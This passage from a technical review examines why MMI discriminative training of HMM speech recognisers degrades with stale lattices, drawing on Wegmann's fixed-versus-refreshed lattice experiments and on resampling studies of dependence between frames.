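| Error, log(1 + M/D) | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| Best path through the lattice | A | A |
| Result of a full decode | A | C |

With the seed model, leaving out C changes the posterior of A by half a percentage point. Training then makes A score 50 times as high as B, and the approximate posterior of A, which leaves out C, rises to 0.98. But C now scores twice as high as A, so a recogniser that searches freely returns C, while the path chosen from the stored lattice is still correct. Error on the training recordings can therefore fall when measured on the stored lattices and rise in a full decode.

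C can win without its own score rising, if A's score falls far enough. If all three final scores were ten times smaller, C would still be at 0.01, where it started, and both posteriors would be the same as in the table.

A lattice built with the trained model would include C, which now accounts for two thirds of the full denominator, and the next update would mainly lower C's score. Wegmann tested this remedy by rebuilding the lattices before every iteration.

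### Phone marks can reverse the sign

The error is certain to be an overestimate only if the score of the correct transcription is exact. Phone marks restrict that score too. Let N′ and D′ be the numerator and the lattice sum computed with phone marks. The approximate log posterior now exceeds the true one by

log[(D + M)/D′] − log(N/N′)

Neither logarithm can be negative, so their difference can have either sign. Suppose the correct transcription and its only rival both score 0.5, and nothing is missing from the lattice. If most of the correct transcription's score under the current model comes from a timing that its phone marks exclude, N′ may be only 0.1. The approximate posterior is then 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, while the true one is 0.5. The criterion therefore underestimates the posterior for this utterance, and its gradient gives the utterance too much weight.

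*A Treatise on FST Lattice Based MMI Training* (Haider, Ng and colleagues, 2022) analyses a stricter method for training neural network recognisers, which keeps only one state path for each transcription. The paper observes that the score of one fixed path can never exceed the total for the correct transcription. Raising N′ therefore raises a lower bound on N, which training is meant to increase. D′ is likewise a lower bound on D + M, but training is meant to reduce D + M, and lowering D′ does not guarantee that.

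One remedy is to keep the stored path for the correct transcription but use the current model to find the best path again for each rival in the lattice. If a rival has n paths, its total score is at most n times the score of its best path, so lowering the best path's score also lowers the upper bound on the total. This bound is very loose because n is enormous, and the argument doesn't cover rivals missing from the lattice. In practice, the change made the stored lattices five times as large and lowered the word error rate by between 1% and 4.6% relative to the standard recipe.

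### What determines the size of the error

The pruning threshold most directly controls which alternatives are lost. A single transcription with a posterior of one in a million does not matter, but 100,000 of them add up to a tenth of the denominator. A threshold can also look safer than it is. CMUSphinx's *MMIE Training in SphinxTrain*, a manual for an open-source recogniser, gives an example in which the search drops a path once its score falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ times the best, a gap of 230 in log score. If the two transcriptions differ only in one word lasting 40 frames, a gain of 5.8 per frame closes that gap. Each frame has 39 numbers, so the gain needed is about 0.15 per number, and many small changes to the Gaussians could provide it if they all favoured the dropped transcription.

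Engineers often judge a lattice by its lattice word error rate, the error rate of the path closest to the correct transcription. In Woodland and Povey's experiments on telephone conversations with 18 hours of training speech, the recogniser's best guess had a word error rate of 24.6% on the training data, while the lattice word error rate was 6.2%. The lattice rate measures how often the right words made it into the lattice, but M also depends on the wrong transcriptions that the lattice lacks and a later model might prefer. Measuring M would require searching the recordings again with the current model, which is the computation that stored lattices are meant to avoid. Wegmann calls the question of how good the lattices need to be part of the method's "black art".

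The CMUSphinx manual warns that the largest lattices may not be the best for training, and Qin and Rudnicky (2010) removed improbable parts of the lattices, which cut computation by about 40% and gave equal or better recognition. This doesn't contradict the analysis above. The manual sets a maximum of five iterations, and in so few the parameters may stay close enough to the seed for the missing rivals to remain unimportant.

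The language model also affects which rivals get into the lattice. Suppose a wrong transcription sounds almost exactly like the correct one, but the language model gives it a probability 10,000 times lower. A threshold of one in a thousand excludes it, and training loses an example of two sounds that the acoustic model can't distinguish. A weaker language model that put the ratio at ten would keep it. Woodland and Povey built their lattices with a bigram model but tried training with probabilities from a unigram model, which depend only on how common each word is. In one comparison on telephone speech, this lowered the best test error from 49.8% to 49.6%. The switch gives more weight to unlikely word sequences that are already in the lattice. It cannot restore those that the bigram model excluded, and it moves the criterion away from the language model that the recogniser will use on new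 speech.

Povey and Woodland, in *Improved Discriminative Training Techniques for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, also tested frame discrimination, which goes to the opposite extreme. It replaces the recogniser in the denominator with all the model's states in parallel, each weighted by how common it is, so any state can follow any other. It needs no stored list that could go out of date, but the denominator now contains many sound sequences that no dictionary or grammar would allow. On one telephone test, frame discrimination had an error rate of 44.8%, compared with 43.9% for lattice-based MMI and 46.0% for maximum likelihood.

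The main choice about timing is how much slack to allow around the phone marks. Woodland and Povey compared an exact-match method, which holds each phone to its stored times, with a full-search method, which lets it start or end about 50 milliseconds (five frames) outside them. In the example with two phones in 20 frames, letting the boundary move by up to five frames either way keeps 93% of the possible paths, compared with 11% for a fixed boundary. Slack of this size allows for small shifts in timing, but it is not enough if training makes a very different alignment more likely.

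The two methods led to noticeably different statistics. The table gives the average number of states per frame with a posterior probability above 0.01.

| | Correct transcription | All transcriptions in the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 3.54 | 8.16 |
| Exact match | 1.78 | 5.58 |

Exact match halved the number for the correct transcription and cut the number for the whole lattice by about a third. Some of this reduction probably comes from how the methods apply the exponent 1/κ. Full search applies it to every frame, which evens out the competition between state paths inside a phone, whereas exact match applies it to each phone's total score.

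Exact match ran about twice as fast, and neither method had a consistently lower word error rate. But Woodland and Povey warned that holding the times constant over several iterations could reduce accuracy. Their comparison covered at most eight iterations, so it could hardly have settled whether this happens.

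## A controlled experiment with fixed and refreshed lattices

If out-of-date lattices make test error rise, building new ones before every iteration should prevent the rise. Wegmann tested this with three runs of MMI training that differ only in what they refresh. The first uses the seed model's lattices throughout, which is the usual practice. The second rebuilds the lattices and phone marks with the current model before each iteration. The third keeps the seed model's lists of transcriptions but recomputes the phone marks.

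All the runs start from the same maximum likelihood seed and use extended Baum-Welch for 100 iterations, with κ = 16 and E = 1. Training updates only the means and variances. The training speech is 66 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, about 37,000 sentences by 284 speakers. The test speech is about an hour long, with 578 sentences by 18 speakers, and uses only words from a 5,000-word vocabulary.

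Wegmann kept the acoustic model small to save computing, with 1,500 states of one Gaussian each. The training set contains nearly 24 million frames, or about 200 for every parameter, so this model is less able than most to memorise its training speech. This makes the experiment useful for finding causes other than overfitting, though a poor guide to how much damage overfitting does in a large recogniser.

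A comparison run of ordinary Baum-Welch, equally long, settles at a test error of 17.7%, so long training is harmless in itself.

### Fixed lattices

With fixed lattices, test error falls by a third in 14 iterations, from 17.7% to 11.6%. It starts to climb after about iteration 20, passes the seed model's error rate after iteration 60, and reaches about 42% at iteration 100 (42.4% in the paper's text, 42.2% in a table). The criterion rises throughout. Its logarithm, which cannot exceed zero, covers 93% of the distance from its starting value to that limit.

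Wegmann also measured the successive models' errors on the training speech, both in a full decode and on the best path through the stored lattices. The table gives all word error rates in per cent.

| Iteration | Test speech | Training speech, full decode | Training speech, stored lattices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 17.7 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| 30 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
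| 40 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 7.2 |
| 60 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 6.1 |
| 70 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| 80 | 26.7 | 33.2 | 4.2 |
| 90 | 34.4 | 45.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 42.2 | 57.3 | 2.6 |

The two columns for training speech start at the same value because the seed model's best path is always in the lattices it built. By iteration 100, the two values are 55 points apart. On these training recordings, the model gets almost every word right when it can choose only among the stored alternatives, but when it searches freely, it makes twice as many errors as the seed model did.

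Overfitting alone cannot produce this pattern, because it would keep the full-decode error on the training speech low. Choosing from the stored lattices is an easier test than full decoding, since every lattice contains the correct transcription. This helps explain why the error in the last column can approach zero, but not why the full-decode error starts to rise.

The timing is less clear. Test error is lowest at iteration 14 and a full point higher by iteration 30. Between iterations 20 and 30, the full-decode error on the training speech is still falling, from 15.6% to 14.9%, so the early part of the rise in test error looks just like overfitting. The two errors rise together only later. Wegmann treats the whole rise as one process, which is consistent with the results, but they establish that process only for the later part. The early part matters more in practice, because nobody who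 checks a validation set would train for 60 iterations.

### New lattices at every iteration

The collapse does not occur when new lattices are generated before every iteration. Test error falls steadily for 25 iterations, reaches 10.1% at iteration 36, and then fluctuates, with peaks between 10.4% and 10.9%. The full-decode error on the training speech settles at 12.3% and varies by about 0.05 points. The criterion rises for 30 iterations, peaks after 50 and keeps oscillating, without approaching its upper limit. The model apparently cannot outscore all the rivals as long as the denominator includes those that score well under the current model.

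The difference between 11.6% and 10.1% is significant at the 0.001 level in a matched-pairs test, which compares two recognisers on the same sentences. Wegmann is still cautious about this difference, because error rates from simple models and small test sets are noisy. But the improvement does not depend on choosing a favourable iteration, because after iteration 36 the worst result with fresh lattices (10.9%) is better than the best result with fixed ones (11.6%).

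The result is also evidence that none of the other explanations accounts for the rise in test error on its own. The run with fresh lattices uses the same training speakers, the same false independence assumption and a criterion that does not count errors. If any of these were enough to make test error rise within 100 iterations, it should have risen in this run too.

Each refresh changes the function that training maximises. Near the current parameters, a fresh lattice gives almost the exact MMI criterion, so each update starts in nearly the right direction. But a step that improves the criterion over one set of lattices can worsen it over the next, and the plotted curve connects values of slightly different functions. This may be one source of the oscillation. Pruning could be another. Once training has pushed a rival below the threshold, the next lattice omits it, so training no longer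 lowers its score and it can return a few iterations later. Extended Baum-Welch can also overshoot even when the lattices are fixed. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

### New phone marks only

When training kept the old transcriptions but refreshed the phone marks, test error fell to 11.5% at iteration 15, stayed level until iteration 22 and then climbed slowly, with large swings. Wegmann continued this run to iteration 390 to see whether the model would become worse than the seed and stay worse. Around iteration 340 the error held steady for a few iterations at 18.2%, just above the seed's 17.7%. At iteration 371 it reached 19.2%.

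| | Fixed lattices | New phone marks only | Everything new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest test error | 11.6% (iteration 14) | 11.5% (iteration 15) | 10.1% (iteration 36) |
| Later test error | 42% at iteration 100 | 18.2% around iteration 340 | Peaks of 10.4 to 10.9% |
| Training error at iteration 100, full decode | 57.3% | 12.2% | 12.3% |
| Training error at iteration 100, stored transcriptions only | 2.6% | 6.4% | Same as full decode |

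New phone marks are enough to prevent the collapse on the training speech. At iteration 100, the full-decode error is 12.2%, compared with 57.3% in the fixed-lattice run, although both runs use equally old lists of transcriptions. With old phone marks, the model only has to score the correct words above their rivals when every phone starts and ends where the seed model put it. Training can achieve this with parameters that fit the sounds badly. A full decode can move the boundaries and find high-scoring paths that training never had to suppress.

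The old transcriptions cause a different problem. When only the phone marks are new, test error rises while the full-decode error on the training speech keeps falling, as expected with overfitting. The table below compares this training error with that of the run in which everything is new.

| Iteration | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
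| New phone marks only | 17.3 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| Everything new | 17.4 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 |

The two runs never differ by more than 0.2 points on the training speech, but only the run with fixed lattices deteriorates on the test speech. Wegmann uses that run to show that the approximation has failed, since the model makes about half as many errors when choosing among the stored transcriptions as it does in a full decode. That is a fair conclusion, but it does not explain why performance falls only on the test speech. The use of a different language model for the test speech does not sufficiently explain this either, because the run with refreshed lattices has the same difference and does not deteriorate.

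Wegmann's general conclusion that the deterioration is not overfitting seems too strong for this run. It is more likely that an old list of rivals lets training exploit peculiarities of the training recordings, and that a fresh list largely prevents this. Overfitting and an out-of-date approximation would then be parts of the same process. Refreshing the lists would weaken that process, and adding more speakers might too, but the experiment tried only refreshing the lists.

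The experiment also did not include a run that added new transcriptions but kept the old timings for those already in the lattice. We therefore know that the collapse does not happen without old phone marks, but not whether old phone marks alone would cause it.

### When each restriction begins to matter

Wegmann compares the runs iteration by iteration to find out when each restriction takes effect. For about the first nine iterations, test error is practically the same in all runs. The criterion, however, is already lower over fresh lattices than over the old lists of transcriptions, while refreshing only the phone marks does not change it. The early overestimate must therefore come from transcriptions missing from the lattices (the missing mass).

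From iteration 10 onwards, the run with everything new has a lower test error than the other two. Those two stay close together until about iteration 27, when the old phone marks start to do noticeable damage. Missing transcriptions therefore do moderate harm almost from the start, while the old phone marks take longer to have an effect but eventually ruin the model.

The iteration numbers are approximate because the argument assumes that runs with the same error rate and criterion have nearly the same parameters, but different parameters can produce the same error rate. However, the early effect of missing alternatives also appears in the fixed-lattice run, where the full-decode training error is already 2.2 points above the stored-lattice error at iteration 10. Test error is still falling then, so the lattice approximation is failing while training is still improving the recogniser.

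### Do the parameters diverge?

In the fixed-lattice run, the scores of the correct transcriptions fall steadily. The denominator falls faster and approaches the numerator, so the criterion rises.

The score of a single frame shows what it would mean for this to continue for ever. Apart from a constant, the log score that a Gaussian gives to a frame y is

−½ · Σᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² − Σᵢ log σᵢ

where i runs over the 39 numbers in the frame. Wegmann sets a floor under each variance, at 1% of that number's total variance in the training data. With the floor in place, the log score can fall without limit only if a mean moves infinitely far away or a variance becomes infinitely large. A finite set of parameters always gives a finite score.

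This leads to a conjecture about training with fixed lattices. If θₖ stands for all the means and variances after k iterations, then as k grows

‖θₖ‖ → ∞ and log (approximate posterior of the correct transcriptions) → 0

The parameters move infinitely far from the origin as the criterion approaches its upper limit. The training problem would then have no sensible solution, much like the "yes" and "no" example, in which the two centres move apart for ever. Wegmann therefore attributes the fault to the criterion and not to extended Baum-Welch, since the algorithm only increases the criterion, as it is designed to do.

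The model at iteration 100 fits the conjecture. Only 10 of roughly 59,000 variances have reached the floor, so training has not raised the criterion simply by shrinking variances to their minimum. Most of the change is in the means. Wegmann measures their spread by fitting an ellipsoid to the 1,500 means, and its volume grows by a factor of 260,000. In 39 dimensions, this is an average stretch of only 38% per direction, but the stretch is very uneven. The longest axis barely changes, while the ratio of the longest to the shortest falls from 950 to 57, so the shortest axis becomes about 17 times as long.

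Many of the means end up well beyond the training data along that direction. The seed model's states differ least from one another there, so Wegmann speculates that this direction also helps least in telling sounds apart. If so, MMI training makes its largest changes where they are least useful for recognition.

The conjecture extrapolates from 100 iterations. For the criterion to reach its upper limit, the parameters must eventually make every correct transcription outscore all its stored rivals by an ever larger margin. This had not happened by iteration 100, when the model still had an error rate of 2.6% within the stored lattices. If a few sentences are impossible to get right, perhaps because of transcription errors, the parameters could stop at very large but finite values, and the test results would be just as bad.

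The results with only new phone marks are even less certain. The criterion and the test error both seem to level off at around iteration 300, but their swings grow. When everything is new, the parameters do not converge either. The small, persistent oscillations suggest that the parameters keep moving within a bounded region.

Other researchers had noticed that the solution can be unbounded. Hsiao and Schultz, in *Generalized Discriminative Feature Transformation for Speech Recognition*, trained a transformation of the sound measurements with MMI and set a target for each score to address this problem. In their experiments, the target for the correct transcription was 10% better than its current log-likelihood, and the targets for its competitors were 10% worse than theirs. Once a score reaches its target, moving it further does not improve the training criterion.

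Heigold and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no one had published a study of the convergence of extended Baum-Welch in the version used in practice, though their reference list does not include Wegmann's paper. In their experiment on strings of German digits, two general-purpose optimisers, Rprop and L-BFGS, converged quickly on the MMI criterion. Extended Baum-Welch fluctuated so much that its best and last iterations had very different error rates. MMI training therefore does not always diverge, and the optimisation algorithm can itself cause instability. But the task had only 2.5 hours of training speech and 215 states, so the results are weak evidence about whether the parameters in Wegmann's run would have kept growing.

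### Smaller steps and a different criterion

Smaller updates delayed the rise in test error but did not prevent it. Wegmann repeated the fixed-lattice run with other values of E, the constant that controls the size of the updates, where a larger E makes them smaller. With E = 2, test error was 15.0% after 100 iterations, the same as with E = 1 after 50. After 200 iterations it was 42.8%, close to the result with E = 1 after 100. Doubling E roughly doubled the number of iterations needed to reach the same point, but the model followed much the same path. E = 0.5 was too small to make the criterion rise at every iteration, and the error exceeded 50% by iteration 90.

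A larger E still helps in practice because the exact stopping point matters less. With E = 2, test error stays between 11.7% and 12.1% from iteration 20 to iteration 60.

Later theory helps explain why smaller steps do not solve the problem. Hsiao and Schultz (2011), in *Generalized Baum-welch algorithm and its implication to a new extended Baum-welch algorithm*, showed that the stabilising term in the update comes from a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Pylkkönen and Kurimo (2012), in *Analysis of Extended Baum–Welch and Constrained Optimization for Discriminative Training of HMMs*, also connected the algorithm to this measure and found that its constraints on the Gaussians were one of the main reasons it performed well. In the update formula, the D imaginary frames match the current Gaussian, not the seed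 model's. The penalty therefore restarts from zero at every iteration, so it limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the seed model.

Wegmann also tried minimum phone error (MPE) training with fixed lattices. Test error fell to 11.7% after only six iterations, about as low as with MMI, but after iteration 50 both the criterion and the test error were trending upwards. The criterion is calculated from expected phone errors only among the stored transcriptions and timings, so it leaves out errors that a free search would make. If it included them, it might be expected to regulate itself, because parameters that drift too far should cause phone errors and so lower the criterion.

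This result, which Wegmann calls preliminary, weakens the idea that test error rises because MMI ignores the number of errors. MPE, a criterion much closer to the error count, did not prevent the rise, whereas fresh lattices prevented it under MMI. The experiment did not include MPE with fresh lattices, so it is unclear whether they would have prevented the rise under MPE too.

The MPE run also used the toolkit's standard I-smoothing setting of τ = 50, which pulls each Gaussian towards its maximum likelihood estimate as strongly as 50 extra frames would. One of the remedies Wegmann proposes is a related penalty that keeps the parameters from straying too far from the seed. Povey and Woodland had already discussed a similar idea, mixing the MMI criterion with maximum likelihood. The MPE result suggests that a mild pull may not be enough.

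Wegmann also proposes rebuilding the lattices only when the parameters have moved far enough to require it. This could avoid most of the computation needed for constant refreshing, but it requires an estimate of that distance, which the experiment does not provide.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment is small, with one collection of read speech, one seed model and a single run for each main condition. A model with many Gaussians per state could overfit more, and could also move away from its seed differently. Earlier experiments with much larger recognisers found no benefit from refreshing the lattices.

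Wegmann also used the test speech to choose the best iteration of each run, which makes all the minima look slightly too good. Such choices are noisy, so the difference between 11.5% and 11.6% is meaningless. But the rise from 11.6% to 42% is far too large to result from this way of choosing.

There appears to be no published replication of the three runs, and no direct reply to them. The closest to a replication is Wegmann and Gillick's work on artificial speech, from the same laboratory, which used the same corpus, toolkit and type of model. They obtained a lowest test error of 12% after 10 iterations. This agrees with the fixed-lattice run, but it is not independent evidence and did not include a comparison with fresh lattices.

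Wegmann nevertheless extends the explanation to everything that earlier work on MMI had called over-training. Wegmann argues that nobody had been able to sum over all transcriptions and state paths, except on tasks such as isolated digits, so every earlier version relied on a similar approximation. It would be surprising if those approximations behaved very differently. This is plausible, but Wegmann did not rerun any of the earlier systems, which differed in size, training data and how they selected the rivals. A task small enough for an exact sum would be a good test. If test error still rose there after long training, out-of-date lattices could not be the general cause.

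Independent work gives stronger evidence that the criterion can diverge from test performance than that the lattices are the cause. Pylkkönen (2009), in *Investigations on discriminative training in large scale acoustic model estimation*, tested MMI and MPE on two Finnish dictation tasks and found that the criterion values did not correlate well with recognition results. The parameter estimation method affected performance regardless of the criterion value. The lattices may therefore not be the only cause, since two models with similar criterion values can perform differently because of how they were trained.

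Hsiao and Schultz worked with an Iraqi Arabic recogniser trained on about 450 hours of speech. When they trained the transformation after the acoustic model, the criterion kept improving while the error on development data became unstable. They concluded that this was probably overfitting, but their competing transcriptions also came from lattices, so the approximation could equally have been the cause. They reported error rates only for held-out speech. A full decode of the training speech, like Wegmann's, would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

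Haider and colleagues ran the closest later test of refreshed timings, using neural networks and a single state path for each transcription. They kept the list of transcriptions fixed, as in Wegmann's run with new phone marks only, and tried refreshing the path of the correct transcription as well as those of its rivals. The table gives their word error rates on British English.

| State paths chosen with the current model | Assistant requests | Dictation |
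|---|---|---|
| None | 6.16% | 6.57% |
| Rivals only | 6.02% | 6.53% |
| Correct transcription only | 6.33% | 7.26% |
| Both | 6.18% | 6.90% |

Refreshing the rivals helped these networks a little, but refreshing the correct transcription did harm. The benefit was much smaller than the difference between 42% and 11%. Haider and colleagues explain that raising the probability of a newly chosen path can lower that of the previous one, so the total for the correct transcription may not rise. Wegmann refreshed the timings of both, but allowed many state paths between each pair of phone marks, which probably made the choice of path less critical.

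Abandoning stored lattices does not necessarily help either. In *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based Sequence Discriminative Training Criteria for LVCSR*, Michel, Schlüter and Ney (2019) used the same language model for both kinds of training and found that lattice-free MMI only matched lattice-based MMI. Lattice-free training also makes approximations, so this is not a comparison with the exact criterion. But it suggests that stored lattices do little harm in ordinary use, even if they do great harm in a run as long as Wegmann's.

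## Experiments on artificial speech, where the right model is known

Rebuilding the lattices prevented the collapse in Wegmann's runs, but this doesn't explain why MMI moves the parameters so far from their maximum likelihood values, or why the first part of that movement helps. Artificial speech sampled from the HMM can help answer both questions, because the parameters that generated it are known. If MMI beats maximum likelihood on such speech, something in the set-up must be wrong.

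Wegmann and Gillick found such a fault by accident. They generated artificial training and test sets from the transcripts of the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, using a small model of the same kind as in the lattice experiment. For each transcript, the program looked up the phones, chose a random number of frames for each state, and drew each frame from that state's Gaussian. As a check, they trained a new maximum likelihood model on the artificial training speech, and it was indistinguishable from the model that had generated the speech.

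### The wrong scale

The seed model had a word error rate of 2.0% on the artificial test speech. MMI training lowered it to 1.3% after 10 iterations and 0.7% after 100, which should not have been possible. After ruling out a bug, Wegmann and Gillick realised that they had set the language model scale κ to 16 out of habit, as they did for real speech. The acoustic scores of artificial speech don't need to be discounted this way, so κ should have been 1. At κ = 1, the seed model's error rate was 0.2%, and the error rate of the MMI-trained models rose steadily with training, reaching 8.9% after 100 iterations.

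A variant of the earlier "yes" and "no" example reproduces this pattern. Each word again produces one measurement x, drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1, centred at 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". This time, nine words in ten are "yes", and the language model has this right. If the model puts the centres at m and −m, its log odds in favour of "yes" are

2mx/κ + log 9

With m = 1 and κ = 1, these are the true log odds, and the recogniser makes as few errors as possible. With m = 1 and κ = 16, the sound has so little effect that the recogniser outputs "yes" almost every time. MMI training at κ = 16 restores the true log odds by setting m = 16. This puts the centres far outside the data, but the error rate is again as low as possible. Scoring this model with κ = 1 changes the log odds to 32x + log 9, so the language model has hardly any effect.

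| Word error rate | Artificial speech | "Yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, κ = 1 | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Seed model, κ = 16 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| After MMI at κ = 16, scored with κ = 16 | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| After MMI at κ = 16, scored with κ = 1 | 8.9% | 14.6% |

In the toy example, one parameter can completely correct the wrong scale. The recogniser has no such parameter, so training had to approximate the correction with many small changes to the means and variances. Wegmann and Gillick report that training generally moved the means away from the frames they had been averaged from.

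When they rebuilt the lattices with κ = 1 and trained again, the parameters did not change from one iteration to the next. The extended Baum-Welch update shows why. Its denominator occupancies depend on the model's posteriors. If the model is right and κ is 1, these posteriors are the true frequencies with which each transcription lies behind such a sound. Over a large training set, the denominator totals therefore match the numerator totals, their differences vanish from the update, and the old mean and variance remain. With κ = 16 the posteriors give too much weight to rivals, so the totals differ and the parameters move. (The match is only approximate here, because the transcripts came from a newspaper and not from the language model. But with so few errors, the correct transcription has nearly all the posterior probability anyway.)

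This is objective mismatch without the usual complications, because the HMM's assumptions hold, there is enough data to recover the right parameters, and the training and test speech come from the same process. The criterion with κ = 16 has its maximum at parameters that are wrong for κ = 1, and more data would only bring the estimates closer to those parameters. Overfitting cannot explain the rise to 8.9% either, since the same models improved on the same unseen speech when scored with κ = 16.

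However, the mistake does not reproduce the original puzzle. In ordinary practice, training and recognition both allow for κ, and when Wegmann and Gillick scored their models that way, test error fell for all 100 iterations. This is surprising because they had built the lattices only once, from the seed model, as in Wegmann's run that collapsed. Old lattices alone are apparently not enough to ruin a model. One possible reason is that recognition of the artificial speech was already 98% correct at the start, so few utterances could still change the parameters, and the lattices probably stayed accurate for longer.

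### A different scale for each phone

Long vowels and short consonants presumably need different discounts, so Wegmann and Gillick also tested whether MMI could repair scales that differ between phones. They again used artificial speech, with lattices made at κ = 1, but multiplied each phone's log acoustic score by a fixed factor of 1 for vowels and silence, 0.8 for half of the other phones and 0.6 for the rest.

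This does far more damage than a uniform scale. Suppose a consonant scores −60 per frame. A factor of 0.6 raises this to −36, so over ten frames the consonant gains 240 on any unscaled phone that fits the sound equally well. The recogniser will then output that consonant in many places where it wasn't spoken. A uniform factor of 1/16 gives no phone such an advantage and only weakens the acoustic scores relative to the language model.

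| Iteration | All phones × 1/16 | Three different factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.58% | 32.40% |
| 10 | 2.60% | 3.81% |
| 20 | 2.04% | 1.96% |
| 50 | 1.47% | 1.16% |
| 100 | 1.16% | 0.93% |

Without any scaling, the error rate stayed at 0.84% throughout. MMI therefore removed nearly all the added errors, and it did so by worsening the average score of every phone, including those that had not been scaled. The phones with a factor of 0.6 changed the most. Their scores stayed far from their original values, but this didn't matter because the criterion depends only on how the scores compare.

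These error rates were measured on the training speech, using the best path through the stored lattices. In Wegmann's later work, that measure kept improving in the fixed-lattice run even as the full-decode error rose sharply. The table therefore shows that MMI can correct the scales among the stored alternatives, but not that a free search would have made equally few errors.

### Which assumption causes the errors

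Whether real acoustic scores are wrongly scaled, and why, is a separate question. If they are, the cause could be the assumption that a state's frames follow a Gaussian with uncorrelated components, the assumption that frames are independent given their states, or both.

Wegmann and Gillick first tested the Gaussian assumption by generating speech that violates it. When the test speech had realistic correlations between the 39 numbers, which the original model ignores, errors rose from 16 to 25 in roughly 9,000 words. Macherey had shown with two clouds of points that MMI can compensate for ignored correlations, but in this recogniser there was little to compensate for. When the speech was drawn from a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian, the model made 37 errors, or 0.4%, compared with about 18% on real speech.

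A check on the scores suggests that real frames deviate from a Gaussian in worse ways than these. If the 39 numbers in each frame followed the model, the variance of a state's frame scores would be 19.5. On real speech, the median variance over the 1,500 states was 54.9, and the lowest was 29.3.

So Wegmann and Gillick turned to a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They adapted it from Bradley Efron's bootstrap, a statistical technique that draws new samples from data already collected. The recogniser assigns every frame of the real recordings to a state, and the program pools the frames of each state. To build a new utterance, it goes through the utterance's sequence of states, draws a random frame from the matching pool for each one, and puts the frame back. The frames are as far from Gaussian as before, but each now comes from a different moment, and often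 from a different speaker, so they are independent.

The unchanged recogniser had an error rate of 0.5% on this resampled speech, whether the urns held frames from the training recordings or the test recordings. Violating the Gaussian assumption therefore causes very few errors when the frames are independent.

Wegmann and Gillick then put some of the dependence back. They divided each test recording into stretches with an unchanging state, averaging 3.4 frames, and mixed real and random frames within each stretch.

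| First frame of each stretch | Remaining frames | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 17.7% |
| Real | Copies of the first | 23.8% |
| Real | Drawn at random | 5.7% |
| Real | Copies of one random frame | 9.4% |
| Drawn at random | Drawn at random | 0.6% |
| Drawn at random | Copies of the first | 4.4% |

If every frame in a stretch is a copy of the first, the recogniser has only one frame's worth of evidence per stretch. With real frames, replacing the copies with the original frames lowers the error by about a quarter, from 23.8% to 17.7%. With random frames, replacing the copies with separate draws lowers it by 86%, from 4.4% to 0.6%. Later frames in a real stretch therefore add much less information than independent frames would, although the model multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent.

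The dependence also extends beyond a single state. Keeping only the first real frame of each stretch, less than a third of all frames, is enough to raise the error from 0.6% to 5.7%. The scores of successive first frames have a correlation of 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the speaker. Part of this correlation is an artefact, because vowels tend to score better than consonants and the two alternate. For the same reason, resampled speech shows a correlation of 0.12 to 0.19, which disappears when the states are put in random order.

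Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann (2011), in *Don't multiply lightly*, made the approach more systematic. They began with entirely simulated speech and replaced one simulated component at a time, such as the state durations, with a real one to measure how many errors each assumption causes.

### What counts as dependence

Resampling removes everything that makes the frames of an utterance deviate from the model together, such as an unusual voice, a badly placed microphone or a slurred word. A slurred word produces a run of misleading frames, and resampling scatters them over many utterances, where normal frames outweigh them. The drop from 18% to 0.5% is the combined effect of removing all these causes, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

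The speaker's voice seems to be a small part of the problem. When Wegmann and Gillick kept a separate set of urns for each speaker, so that every new utterance contained only one person's frames, the error rate was 2.0%. They suspect that even this rate is too high, because some urns held so few frames that the same ones were drawn repeatedly.

Pronunciation may matter more, at least in conversation. Earlier work at Dragon Systems, a speech recognition company, tested a recogniser on real and simulated telephone conversations (McAllaster and Gillick, 1999, *Studies in Acoustic Training and Language Modeling Using Simulated Speech Data*). Its error rate was 48.2% on the real calls and 4.3% on speech simulated with dictionary pronunciations. The rate rose to 41.3% when the simulation used the sounds that human listeners had transcribed from the calls. In 72 minutes of conversation, speakers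 pronounced "that" in 117 different ways, while the recogniser's dictionary had only two. McAllaster and Gillick concluded that varied pronunciation caused most of the errors.

Larry Gillick was an author of both papers, and although their diagnoses look different, they can be reconciled. If someone says "dat" and the dictionary has only "that", the recogniser will still assign the first few frames to the states of "th". Those frames all deviate from the states in the same way, so they are statistically dependent, given the states. Resampling would therefore attribute the effect of a wrong dictionary entry to dependence between frames. People reading a newspaper aloud presumably pronounce words more carefully, so the effect should be smaller in the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, but the resampling results do not measure its size.

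The shape of the distributions still matters in practice. Wegmann and Gillick mention that giving each state ten Gaussians instead of one lowers the error on the real test speech from 18% to 12%, and that a larger, more elaborate model gets it below 6%. A poor fit that is harmless when frames are independent can increase the error rate when the same misfit repeats for ten frames in a row. Wegmann and Gillick believe that the remaining errors are due to dependence.

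### Does discriminative training compensate for it?

Wegmann and Gillick believe that MMI improves recognition by compensating, in a "very crude and indirect" way, for the dependence between frames. Gillick, Wegmann and Gillick (2012) developed this argument with resampling experiments in *Discriminative training for speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence*. They concluded that discriminative training, and minimum phone error (MPE) training in particular, appears to compensate for the false assumption that frames are independent.

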